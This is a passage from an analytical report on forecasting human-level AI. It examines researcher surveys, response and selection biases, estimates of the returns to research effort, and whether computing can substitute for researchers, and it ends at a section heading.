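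The five medians for 2016 add up to 210%. If each input contributed separately to progress, halving one would remove half of its share, and the five losses would add up to only 50%. Part of the excess comes from overlap, since funding pays for researchers and researchers produce the algorithms. But the medians for researchers, hardware and data, which overlap less, still add up to 120%. Taken at face value, the answers mean that the inputs multiply one another's effects, as they would if researchers and computers each achieved little without enough of the other. Many participants may also have simply written a number near 50 for anything they considered important.

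In October 2023, AI Impacts put the same questions to a much larger sample. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that participants expected a slower fall in computing costs to reduce AI progress the most, and halving researcher effort or algorithmic progress to reduce it the least. Grace and colleagues interpret the fairly even answers as evidence against the common view that cheap computing is the main driver of progress. However, the answers could also be even because people who were unsure what the question meant gave middling answers to everything.

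In the 2025 journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report a wide range of views on every input and many more answers of 0% and 100% than they expected. They suspect that some participants misunderstood the question. It is hard to believe that having half as many researchers for a decade would have made no difference (0%) or prevented all progress (100%). The 100% answers also make it impossible to average the elasticities, because they imply an infinite elasticity. The median is still usable if the extreme answers fall about equally on both sides, but it then depends on the middle answers, which may have been guesses.

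### What more money would do

In an older survey, *How long until human-level AI?* (2011), Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel asked about a large increase in funding instead of a cut. They questioned 21 people at AGI-09, a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI). Eleven worked or studied at universities, including six PhD students, and 17 of the 21 said they were actively doing AI research.

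According to AI Impacts' summary, *AGI-09 Survey*, the median participant gave AI a 10% chance of passing a Turing test by 2020, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. In a Turing test, a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. When some participants asked which version to consider, the interviewers suggested an hour-long one, because a chatbot might use tricks to pass a five-minute one. Passing a Turing test is a lower bar than human-level AI as this report defines it.

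Participants also gave dates assuming that AGI research received $100 billion, although some forms said $1 billion because of a typo. The dates moved by only a few years. Even the smaller sum was about six times the 2011 budget of the US National Science Foundation's division for intelligent systems.

This result is very hard to reconcile with the AI Impacts answers. In 2016, the median participant thought that half the funding would have meant 40% less progress, an elasticity of 0.74. If the extra money in Baum's question multiplied funding only tenfold, that elasticity would make progress about 5.5 times faster and shorten the 31 years from 2009 to 2040 to less than six. With the same tenfold increase, a shift of three years would imply an elasticity of only 0.04.

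The gap probably has more than one cause. Halving a budget forces a laboratory to drop useful projects, while a tenfold increase may pay for work that few people can do. Training a researcher takes years, so money can't enlarge a small field quickly. People who attend an AGI conference may also believe that the field lacks ideas more than funds. Some of them doubted that the money would help if funders concentrated it on a few approaches. A strong majority expected human-level AI to come from designs that combine several techniques, and they had reason to fear that a large programme would back something else.

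Since then, companies have concentrated enormous sums on one approach, large neural networks, and AI has improved much faster. This counts against the view that money makes little difference, although much of the money was spent on computers, which the participants may not have had in mind. Because the survey had 21 answers and used two versions of the question, it is poor evidence about the effect of funding, though it does show what one small community believed in 2009.

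### Asking how far a subfield has come

To answer questions about half the effort or a hundred billion dollars in funding, people have to imagine conditions they have never seen. Hanson's method instead extrapolates from the average pace researchers have seen in their own subfields, which gives 180 years in the worked example.

AI Impacts included a version of this in the 2016 survey. Participants named the area in which they had worked longest and considered where it stood when they started (A), where it stood at the time of the survey (B), and where it would need to be for software to have roughly human-level abilities at the tasks studied in that area (C). They then estimated what fraction of the distance from A to C the area had already covered. If a person has worked for t years and the fraction is f, the time left at the same rate of progress is t(1 − f)/f.

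Hanson had found that the method gave much later dates than asking people directly. In 2023 it did not. Grace and colleagues report a median projection of 19 years, compared with a forecast of 24 years when they asked directly. (The formula in their appendix counts from the year the participant started. If they did not subtract the years already worked, the 19 should be a few years lower.)

They think the projection is too long because it doesn't account for acceleration. In 2023, 60% of participants said their area had progressed faster in the second half of their time in it, while 17% said the first half. The 2016 answers were similar.

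The results may differ from Hanson's partly because of how long participants had been in the field. Participants in 2023 had worked in their area for a median of only five years, so many compared two periods of about two and a half years. In the worked example with 10% growth and an elasticity of 1, a researcher who joined the field five years ago would calculate 101 years instead of 180, because they have seen only the recent, faster progress. If many researchers are new to the field, Hanson's dates therefore come out earlier, even if everyone judges the field's progress correctly.

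Surveys of authors also give more weight to popular subfields. When an area starts to advance quickly, students and companies move into it, so more of the participants come from that area than from slow ones. The median participant will therefore have seen faster progress than the median subfield has made. This weighting would be right if the fast areas are the ones that lead to human-level AI, but not if some slow, neglected area holds the others back.

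It is also unclear which subfields must reach human level before AI as a whole does. Grace and colleagues point out that some participants named a set of tasks, such as speech recognition, while others named a method, such as reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards. A single successful method could make progress in the other subfields unnecessary. The median over subfields is then only loosely related to the date of human-level AI, and its closeness in 2023 to the direct forecast could be a coincidence.

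### The dates and the effort they assume

The direct question concerns high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which AI Impacts defines as the point when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is more demanding than human-level AI, because the machines have to be both better than people and cheaper. Participants who received a second version of the question gave dates for the full automation of labour, when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Grace and colleagues combined each group's answers as follows:

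| | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 50% chance of full automation of labour | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

The last two rows describe nearly the same event, but their 2023 forecasts are about 70 years apart. Wording also made a large difference within the HLMI question. In 2023, people asked when the chance of HLMI would reach 50% gave 17 years, while the probabilities others gave for fixed years implied 34.

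The HLMI question includes the assumption that human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption, but it doesn't specify how much research to expect. Some participants may assume the field stays the same size, while others may assume it keeps growing 10% a year. A forecaster who moves the survey's 2047 date earlier because the field is growing may therefore count the same growth twice.

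The answers about AI systems that do research are equally unclear. In 2016, AI Impacts found that participants who considered specific jobs gave even odds that machines could replace AI researchers within 50 years, while those who considered HLMI directly gave even odds of reaching it within 40. HLMI covers every task, including AI research, so it can't arrive before machines can do AI research. If participants gave so little thought to the order of events, their HLMI dates probably don't reflect a considered view of how much automated researchers would speed up progress.

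Between the summer of 2022 and the autumn of 2023, the date survey participants gave for a 50% chance of HLMI became 13 years earlier, going from 37 years away to 24. For a rise in research effort to explain this, participants would have had to learn that effort would be 2.3 times as large as they had thought, assuming an elasticity of 0.51, or 2.8 times as large with an elasticity of 0.42. Nothing in the publication counts for those years suggests a surprise that large. ChatGPT appeared between the two surveys, and it seems much more likely that participants reacted to what AI could now do.

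### Who answers

Survey dates can also shift because different people respond. The clearest group difference in the AI Impacts surveys is between researchers who were undergraduates in different regions. In 2016, the Asian undergraduate group expected HLMI in 30 years and the North American group expected it in 74. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues found that the Asian group still gave earlier dates than everyone else, but by only 11 years. Neither survey explains why the groups differ.

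A change in the mix of nationalities could therefore shift the average date even if nobody changed their mind. If the share of researchers educated in Asia rose by 20 percentage points, which is possible given the surge of submissions from China, the average date would come forward by about two years with a gap of 11 years, or by about nine with the 44-year gap of 2016.

The field has also become much larger. In 2022, AI Impacts found addresses for authors at two conferences and contacted a random half of them, about 4,300 people. In 2023, it covered six venues and started from about 21,800 names. Grace and colleagues found that authors from the two original conferences and authors from the four new venues gave HLMI dates within three months of each other, so the wider sample can't have caused the 13-year drop.

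The median of five years in an area gives an independent check on the growth of the field. If nobody left and the number of researchers grew at a constant rate, that median would mean the field doubled every five years, or grew by 15% a year. The true rate is probably lower, because many PhD students leave research, which keeps average experience low even without growth, and people who switch areas have been in AI longer than their answer suggests. The 15% estimate lies between the 8.8% and 17% a year that different paper counts give.

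Newcomers do not necessarily give earlier dates. Grace and colleagues divided participants into four groups by time in the field and found no significant difference in when the groups expected HLMI. They also found no significant difference by number of citations. Each group contained only 36 to 65 people, so the comparison could have missed a gap of several years, but it would probably have detected a very large effect of experience.

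Non-response is a bigger concern. Only 17% of those contacted took part in 2022, and 15% in 2023. If the 85% who didn't take part in 2023 would have given dates ten years later on average, the true average for the field would be 8.5 years later than the survey average. AI Impacts tried to prevent this bias by paying participants $50 and describing the topic vaguely in its invitations. It then looked up public information on 369 people who had answered and 589 who had not. People from industry were only 61% as common among those who answered, and authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person contacted.

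The shortage of people from industry matters for forecasts based on effort, because the frontier laboratories probably contribute much more to progress than you would expect from their headcount. Their staff also see unreleased systems. But most of the characteristics that AI Impacts checked had no significant relation to the answers about HLMI.

### Selection of optimists or better information

People who work on artificial general intelligence (AGI) tend to give earlier dates for human-level AI than other AI researchers. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked four groups in 2012 and 2013 when machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median date for a 50% chance was 2040 among people who had attended AGI conferences, 2048 among participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of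 AI, and 2050 in each of the other two groups, the hundred most-cited AI authors and members of the Greek AI association. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's collection of published predictions, people who work on AGI also gave earlier dates than other AI researchers.

AGI researchers may expect AGI sooner than others do because people who already think it is near are more likely to make it their career. Another possible explanation is that they know more about the problem because they study it all day. AI Impacts favours the first explanation for the AGI-09 conference, whose attendees it describes as probably highly selected for optimism.

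Selection almost certainly plays a part. It can happen when people choose which conference to attend and when they decide whether to fill in a questionnaire. In Müller and Bostrom's poll, 65% of the AGI group answered but only 29% of the most-cited authors did. The poll doesn't show whether the authors who didn't answer would have given later dates.

Such selection does not appear to be strong among the ordinary AI researchers in the AI Impacts surveys, since only 7.6% of participants said in 2023 that they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive. The surveys are therefore less vulnerable to selection than a poll at an AGI conference, but most of their answers come from people who have given the question limited thought.

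Grace and colleagues had the same problem with their data on risk. Of the participants who had thought a lot about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, 71% gave more than a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, compared with 34% of those who had thought little about them. They point out that thinking about a topic should improve predictions, but that worried people also think about it more. A single survey can't separate these two effects. AI Impacts took a step towards separating them in 2022, when it contacted people who had completed earlier surveys to compare the same researchers' answers over time.

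Past predictions can also be checked against later results, which so far do not support the cautious majority. In 2016, the median participant who named a year gave a 50% chance that AI would match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a difficult mathematics contest for university students, within 35 years. Eight years later, DeepMind's AlphaProof performed at silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. That contest is for school pupils and a silver medal is not first place, so the prediction had not yet failed, but 2051 already looked much too late. The AGI researchers' early dates may have been partly right, even if their reasons were bad.

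Forecasters from outside the field are another useful comparison, because they did not choose a career based on their views about AI. In 2023, the median forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus for the first general AI system was 2039, eight years earlier than the AI Impacts participants' date for HLMI. By 2025 the median had moved to 2031, and the site's list of questions showed October 2032 in July 2026. Metaculus users choose which questions to answer, so their forecasts may have a selection bias of their own, and the criteria in their question are easier to meet than those for HLMI.

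For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts when AGI would arrive, and put the same question to superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting events. AGI here means AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming AGI arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters.

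The median of 2050 assumes arrival this century, which was given an 80% chance, so the chance of arrival by 2050 is only about 40%. The experts' unconditional date is therefore later than the 2047 of the AI Impacts survey three years earlier, even though their definition leaves out physical work. Some of the difference may come from the requirement that most of the panel agree. But the superforecasters gave a slightly earlier date than the experts, which is hard to explain if the experts were mainly people who had entered the field because they were optimistic. The Institute said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

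## How much faster progress goes with more researchers

The researchers in the AI Impacts surveys could only guess how much a smaller field would have slowed AI. Economists have tried to measure the effect in fields that have records of both the effort and the results. They use an ideas production function, an equation that gives the rate of technical progress from the number of researchers and the progress already made:

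dA/dt = δ L^λ A^φ

A is the level of technology, such as the number of transistors on a chip, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant that depends on the units.

The exponent λ (lambda) allows for duplicated work. Doubling the number of researchers doubles yearly progress if λ is 1, but raises it by only 41% if λ is ½, because some researchers repeat what others are doing. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) cites a review of earlier estimates that found fairly strong diminishing returns of this kind, which suggests that λ is well below 1.

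The exponent φ (phi) describes how past progress affects later progress. Better tools and theories push it up, while the exhaustion of easy ideas pushes it down. The effect is easier to see in percentage terms, which come from dividing both sides by A:

growth rate of A = δ L^λ A^(φ−1)

If φ is 1, A drops out of the right-hand side, and a field of constant size improves its technology by the same percentage every year. If φ is below 1, the same field's percentage improvement shrinks each year, which economists describe as ideas getting harder to find. If φ is above 1, the percentage improvement grows each year, even without more researchers.

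### Reading the returns from two growth rates

Suppose technology grows at a constant rate g_A while the number of researchers grows at a constant rate g_L. The left side of the last equation is then constant, so the right side must be too. But L^λ rises at the rate λg_L, and A^(φ−1) falls at the rate (1−φ)g_A. The two cancel only if they are equal, which gives

g_A = λ/(1−φ) × g_L

Economists call λ/(1−φ) the returns to research, r. It is the number of times technology doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. In this steady state, a forecaster can calculate r by dividing the growth rate of technology by the growth rate of research input. Both rates are continuous, so a doubling every two years is 35% a year, not 41%. When λ is 1, A is proportional to cumulative effort to the power r, which is Wright's law with researcher-years in place of units produced.

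In the steady state, the speed of progress depends on the field's growth rate, not its size. This undermines part of the worked example in the first section, where a field had covered 10% of the distance to its goal in 20 years, and counting effort instead of years cut the estimated remaining wait from 180 years to 23. That calculation assumed that a researcher-year always covers the same distance. If we measure distance in doublings of A, this means φ is 1. If φ is below 1 and the field is in its steady state, technology doubles at a constant pace even though effort grows 10% a year. The remaining 90% then takes 180 years, the same as in a calendar forecast, and the field would have to keep growing for all that time. Counting researchers changes such a forecast only when the field's growth rate changes or the field has not yet reached its steady state.

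A sudden increase in the size of the field still helps. Suppose the number of researchers grows 10% a year, doubles overnight, and then grows 10% a year again. From then on, the field is always as large as it would otherwise have been 7.3 years later, so technology can never get more than 7.3 years ahead of its old path. The lead grows faster when λ is higher. Ten years after the doubling, it is 5.0 years if λ is 1 and 3.1 years if λ is ½. The value of r doesn't affect either number, because higher returns speed up the old path as much as the new one. By the same method, the survey medians of 30% and 25% less progress after a decade with half the researchers correspond to λ values of about 0.65 and 0.5 respectively.

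### Computer chips and the wider economy

The best-known evidence that φ is below 1 comes from computer chips. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years for nearly half a century. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) reports that the number of researchers needed for each doubling rose more than 18-fold over that time. If φ and λ had both been 1, 18 times as many researchers would have made progress 18 times as fast, and the number of transistors on a chip would now double every 41 days.

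Bloom and colleagues define research productivity as the growth rate of technology divided by the number of researchers. For chips, it fell 6.8% a year. Chip density grew at a nearly constant 35% a year, so the number of researchers must have risen by about 6.8% a year, or 18-fold in 42 years. Dividing 35% by 6.8% gives an r of 5.1, which means each doubling of research effort coincided with about five doublings of chip density. If λ was 1, φ was 0.80.

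Ideas in this field became much harder to find, but the returns to research effort (r) were still very high. Both can be true because the difficulty of finding ideas concerns what a constant number of researchers can achieve, while r compares the growth of technology with the growth of effort.

Returns look much lower in most other areas. Research productivity fell about 5% a year in seed yields and at a similar rate in the treatment of cancer and heart disease. For the US economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues found that research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth had, if anything, slowed. They estimated effort by dividing spending on research and other intellectual property by the earnings of highly educated workers, much as a forecaster would convert AI budgets into researcher-years. Their central estimate implies an r of 0.32.

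One objection to such totals is that researchers may have spread out over more products. If each product has as many researchers as before, research on each may be as productive as ever, even though the total has soared. Bloom and colleagues therefore studied single technologies, such as chips. Counts of AI researchers have the same problem, since including people who apply existing methods to medicine or physics makes research on general methods look less productive than it is.

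These data may not even show that researchers matter. Erdil and colleagues refitted the figures for the US economy and got an r of 0.25, close to the original. But effort and productivity had both risen so steadily that their correlation was 0.974, so the 67 years of data were worth only about three independent observations for estimating λ and φ separately. The data could not rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that extra researchers contributed nothing (p = 0.13). Most people have other reasons to believe that research causes technical progress, so this is a weak argument against it. But the estimate of r depends on an assumption that the data barely support.

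### Estimates for AI software

For AI, the technology in question is usually software efficiency, which doubles when a new algorithm reaches the same result with half the computing power. Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated r for five kinds of software.

The best data came from Stockfish, a free chess program that volunteers keep improving. They test each proposed change in many games, so there are records of how much each new version improved and how many tests they ran. Efficiency grew 55% a year and the number of tests grew 23% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 2.4. However, a statistical model fitted to the whole series gave only 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15.

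The shortcut of dividing one growth rate by the other failed because Stockfish was not in a steady state. In the fitted model λ is 0.39, and with effort growing 23% a year, the program's growth rate would take around eight years to move halfway towards its steady-state value, but the series covers only eleven years. Efficiency also jumped in 2020, when the developers added a small neural network for judging positions. AI research has also grown unevenly and had jumps, so the shortcut could mislead a forecaster there just as badly.

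The Stockfish data provide some evidence that effort matters, since a λ of zero fits them significantly worse (p = 0.004). But people may also run more tests when the program is improving quickly, in which case progress causes effort and the estimate could be too high or too low. AI as a whole has the same problem, because successes attract students and investors. The Stockfish data also count tests rather than people, so they show the effect of more experiments at least as much as that of more researchers.

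For the other four kinds of software, the team had only an average growth rate of efficiency, which it compared with the number of people publishing on the subject. The averages cover between four years (reinforcement learning) and 21 (SAT solvers). It began with a very wide prior, a 90% range for r from 0.03 to 37, and updated it on that single growth rate. The resulting medians were all above 1:

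| Software | Efficiency doubles every | Median r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
| SAT solvers, which test whether a logical formula can be true | 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |
| Linear programming, used to plan the best use of limited resources | 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |

These ranges understate the uncertainty, because a single observation can't test whether the equation fits. The two-year doubling for SAT solvers is a rough estimate that combines the usual rate for hardware with a paper's remark that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, which summarizes these results, gives more weight to Stockfish than to any of the four.

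The estimate of r depends more on which researchers are counted than on the statistics. For computer vision, Erdil and colleagues counted only authors whose work involved both vision and deep learning, a small group in 2012. Their figures imply that this group grew about 90% a year. If they had used ETO's 17% annual growth for all AI articles, dividing the growth rates would have given an r of 5.9 instead of 1.4. The narrow count leaves out methods the field borrowed from elsewhere, while the broad count includes thousands of people who never worked on anything related.

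A forecaster must therefore apply r to the measure of effort used to estimate it. Combining the r of 1.4 for vision with Stanford HAI's 8.8% growth in AI papers would give 13% growth in efficiency a year, but the computing needed for a given result in language models has recently fallen about threefold a year.

That last figure comes from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025), who extended the method to language models in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Measuring effort by published papers, they got a central estimate of r above those for vision and reinforcement learning, again with a very wide range. They also tried measuring effort by OpenAI's staff and computing power since late 2022. OpenAI's spending on computing grew at a continuous rate of 1.3 a year (about 3.7-fold), its staff at 0.85 (2.3-fold), and software efficiency at 1.1 (threefold).

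To combine the two inputs, Ho and Whitfill gave computing a weight of 0.67 and staff a weight of 0.33. Effort then grew at 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 = 1.15 a year, so r is 1.1/1.15, or 0.96. With the slower staff growth of 60% a year that Whitfill used in another paper, r would be 1.07. These values fall on either side of 1, the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration in simple models of automated research.

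These inputs leave out university research, which OpenAI relies on. Academic staff and computing have probably grown more slowly, so including them would raise r. Ho and Whitfill also had to assume that efficiency improved at a constant rate, although models trained to reason at length may have made it improve faster.

The r of 0.96 measures the return to growing staff and computing power together. If only the staff grows, effort rises only a third as fast, and the effective return to researchers is about 0.32. Doubling the staff would then eventually make the software only 25% more efficient. Ho and Whitfill adjust all their estimates of r this way, and every adjusted estimate is below 1.

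Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* also adjusts for limited computing but gives a range of 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. Its estimate differs partly because it allows for AI systems becoming smarter as well as more numerous, an adjustment that does not apply to a forecast based on human researchers.

### Compute to the power 0.2, labour to the power 0.8

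Douglas and Verstyuk also treat labour and computing as separate inputs, but they give labour by far the larger role:

Y = c K^0.2 L^0.8

In this formula, Y is a measure of AI output, K is computing power, L is labour and c is a constant. The formula is a Cobb–Douglas function, so each exponent is an elasticity. Doubling labour raises output by 74%, while doubling computing power raises it by 15%.

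Douglas and Verstyuk based the exponents on the share of value added that goes to pay, rather than fitting them to the history of AI. In a competitive market, a firm hires people and buys machines until an extra dollar spent on either adds the same amount to output. If the firm's output follows this formula, the share of value added that goes to pay equals the exponent on labour. That share was 80% in the US research and development industry, according to a 2017 figure, so labour gets an exponent of 0.8 and everything else gets 0.2. In the US economy as a whole, the share not going to pay was about 45%.

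They converted each year's US investment in computers into computing power by dividing it by the price of a unit of processing speed, then added up the results for past years. Nearly all the growth in this total comes from falling prices. For labour, they used the census count of computer scientists and analysts from 1970 onwards. They compared the formula's predictions with six measures of output, adjusting only the constant for each one. The R² in the table is the share of the variation in output that the formula accounts for.

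| Measure of AI output | Observations | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Patents | 25 | 0.93 |
| Papers | 26 | 0.88 |
| Ratings of the best chess programs | 22 | 0.79 |
| Index of machine learning benchmarks | 14 | 0.73 |
| Score on one language test | 9 | 0.71 |
| Score on one image recognition test | 12 | 0.66 |

Douglas and Verstyuk built the index from results on 8,858 task-dataset pairs. It rises when somebody beats a record or when new tests appear.

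These fits are less impressive than they look, because output, computing and labour all rose for decades, and any smooth curve with roughly the right slope will have a high R². Douglas and Verstyuk point out that their fit does much better than a curve that doubles every two years, but such a curve is easy to beat.

Papers and patents doubled about every ten years, while computing power (K) doubled every two. One proposed explanation is simply that K^0.2 also doubles every ten years, since it doubles once for every five doublings of K. But this accounts for all of the growth before counting any contribution from labour. If the number of researchers also grew 3% a year, the formula would predict a doubling every 7.5 years, or every 6.4 years at 5% growth.

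The labour series grew faster than total US employment, though its growth was much slower after 2000. If the ten-year doubling is right, something must have offset labour's contribution. Computing power may have grown more slowly than the round number suggests, or c may have fallen as ideas became harder to find, which the formula does not allow for. Douglas and Verstyuk report that papers and patents were mostly above the predictions in the early decades and mostly below them in the past ten years, as we would expect if the predicted curve is too steep.

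The benchmarks have the opposite problem, since the index and the chess ratings doubled every two and a half to three years. Douglas and Verstyuk explain this mainly by the growing share of computing devoted to AI. The computing used to train leading models doubled every six months from 2010 to 2022. Computing raised to the power 0.2 therefore doubled every two and a half years, so computing alone is again enough to explain the trend.

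The value of 0.8 for labour is therefore based entirely on the payroll figures, and the history of AI does little to confirm it. Growth in the number of researchers may well have mattered a great deal, but a model that leaves it out explains these trends about as well as one that includes it.

The formula also makes it harder to estimate effort from publications, because in it the number of papers increases with computing power even if nobody joins the field. If computing power doubles every two years, Stanford HAI's 8.8% annual growth in papers would mean that the number of researchers grew only 1.9% a year. This is hard to believe for 2013 to 2024, and it suggests that computing power increases the number of papers less than the formula implies.

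### Payroll at laboratories that buy computing

Payroll shares from ordinary research firms are a poor guide to AI laboratories. Ho and Whitfill report that in 2024 OpenAI spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on computing for research, so computing made up 59% of the total. When they counted only research staff and included stock compensation and a broader set of research costs, computing made up about 75%. By Douglas and Verstyuk's reasoning, the exponent on labour at OpenAI should be between 0.25 and 0.41 rather than 0.8.

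With an exponent of 0.8, losing half its researchers would cut a laboratory's output by 43%. With OpenAI's shares, the loss would be between 16% and 25%, at or just below the survey medians. The right exponent for a forecast depends on where progress comes from. Most AI researchers don't work at laboratories with billion-dollar computing budgets, and 0.8 may be about right for a typical university group. If a few companies produce most of the advances that lead to human-level AI, a forecast should use their lower exponent, and hiring speeds progress less than a count of the whole field would suggest.

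Reasoning from spending shares also assumes that spending reflects what each input adds today. A laboratory may buy more computing power than it can use now because it expects to need it later, or keep scarce researchers mainly so that a competitor can't hire them.

A Cobb–Douglas function also implies that each input's share of spending stays constant, so if computing gets cheaper, firms buy just enough more of it to offset the lower price. But the share that AI laboratories spend on computing appears to have risen, and a formula that allows for this needs one more parameter.

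### Whether compute can replace researchers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used a function with a constant elasticity of substitution. It combines research computing K and labour L into a single amount of effective research effort F:

F = [γ K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The weight γ reflects the importance of computing. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If wages rise 1% relative to the price of computing, a laboratory that minimizes its costs will raise its ratio of computing to staff by σ percent. The function becomes Cobb–Douglas when σ = 1. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough of one can make up for a shortage of the other. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer input limits progress no matter how much of the other is available.

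Better researchers can save computing by designing smaller experiments and dropping bad ideas before testing them. But researchers still have to test the surviving ideas, and even a thousand more of them couldn't do that without computers.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the behaviour of four laboratories, OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, between 2014 and 2024. For each of 27 observations, each covering one laboratory in one year, they estimated the number of staff, their pay, the price of renting chips and the computing used for research. They measured how strongly the ratio of computing to staff rose with the ratio of pay to chip prices.

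The estimated elasticity of substitution between people and computing was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which means that one can easily replace the other. Over the decade, computing became far cheaper relative to staff, and laboratories increased their computing per employee by an even larger proportion. Computing's share of spending therefore rose, as happens when one of two substitutes gets cheaper.

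A second version of the model gave the opposite result. Whitfill and Wu reasoned that researchers need experiments close in size to the best current models, which keep growing. They therefore replaced the amount of research computing with the number of near-frontier experiments it allowed. This number is proportional to research computing divided by the computing used for training. The estimate of σ was then −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is not statistically distinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

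The two versions disagree because the first uses the price of a unit of computing, which fell, while the second uses the price of a frontier experiment, which rose faster than wages because each experiment used so much more computing. The share of spending on staff fell in both versions. In the first, this means that laboratories were switching to computing as it became cheaper. In the second, they were spending a larger share on experiments even though these had become more expensive, as firms do when they can't manage without something.

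Both results rely on weak data, and the second is especially fragile. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing over time, so they assumed that it was always a third of training computing, a ratio based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of frontier experiments constant. Training computing also appears on both sides of the second equation, as an explanatory variable and, divided by three, in the quantity to be explained, which is partly why the R² is as high as 0.98. The headcounts also include people who do no research, which would distort the estimates if the share of researchers changed.

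The first version has better data, but its logic may be flawed. If raw computing were the right input, adding the size of training runs to the equation should not have changed σ, yet it changed the estimate completely. On the other hand, computing per researcher has changed by orders of magnitude since 2014. If raw computing and people were strong complements, a shortage of one would by now have nearly stopped progress, which has not happened. This argument is weaker against the second version, because the number of frontier experiments per researcher has changed far less.

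The choice between the two may matter less than it seems for a forecast that depends on the number of human researchers. The next table shows how much effective effort rises if a laboratory that initially spends two-thirds of its budget on computing adds staff but no more computing.

| Elasticity of substitution σ | Staff doubles | Staff grows tenfold | Unlimited staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 1.30 times | 3.2 times | No limit |
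| 1 | 1.26 times | 2.2 times | No limit |
| 0.83 | 1.25 times | 1.9 times | 7.6 times |
| 0.2 | 1.10 times | 1.11 times | 1.11 times |

Unless σ is close to zero, doubling the staff raises effort by 25–30%. The value of σ makes a large difference only when the workforce grows enormously, as it might if AI systems took over the work. Tom Davidson, in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, calculates that with a σ of 0.83, an unlimited supply of superhuman researchers would speed up software progress about 30-fold. The formula gives this limit if people and computing have equal weight. If computing has two-thirds of the weight, the limit falls to 7.6, so the estimate of OpenAI's budget shares affects this result as much as a fairly large change in σ would.

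The formula also treats computing as one input, although laboratories use it in several ways. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes computing for experiments, for running AI models and for training new ones, and notes that a shortage of any of them could hold back progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves out computing for experiments and focuses on the separate tasks that make up research, where slow work on one task limits the value of fast work on the rest.

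Staff, computing and model size all rise together in the company data, so more years of it would not settle the value of σ. Ho and Whitfill propose experiments instead. A laboratory could give researchers randomly chosen amounts of computing and compare how many useful improvements they find. It could also test how often methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones. If they nearly always do, researchers can make progress with small experiments, and the growing size of frontier models is less of an obstacle. The second test is expensive, because confirming that a method works at the largest scale takes a training run of that size.

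## Forecasts that treat each rise in researcher-years as a chance of success

A forecaster who uses an ideas production function to predict a date has to decide how high the level of technology must rise before AI matches people, and nobody knows how high that is. Davidson avoids this problem by treating AI research as a series of attempts that have all failed so far and estimating the chance that one of the next attempts succeeds. An attempt can be a calendar year or a given rise in the total amount of research. Counting research instead of years roughly doubles his estimate of that chance.

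He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when the Dartmouth conference founded AI as a field. Every year this person learns how much work and computing went into AI research, and that AGI still does not exist. By AGI he means human-level AI that costs no more than a person. He asks what this person should believe about the years ahead.

### Laplace's rule

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident we should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if we know only that it has risen on each of the past N days. He assumed that it rises with the same unknown probability p every day, and that before the first day all values of p between 0 and 1 were equally likely. This gives a probability of (N + 1)/(N + 2), as if we had seen one extra success and one extra failure before we started counting.

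By 2020 the AI field had gone 64 years without AGI. If each of those years counts as a failed attempt, Laplace's rule gives a 65/66 chance that the next year fails too. The chance that all of the next 16 years fail is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81, or about 80%, which leaves about a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

Davidson rejects this figure because the same rule, applied in 1956 with no trials yet observed, would have given a 50% chance of success in the first year and 91% within ten years. Ambitious research projects hardly ever succeed that fast. The prediction also depends on the length chosen for a trial. The chance of success in the first decade is 83% if a trial lasts two years and 99% if it lasts a month.

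The early optimism in Laplace's rule still raises the forecast after 64 failures. Under the rule, those failures are the only reason to doubt that AGI will arrive next year. A sensible person would also have had doubts before the work began, and including them lowers the forecast for every later year.

### The four inputs

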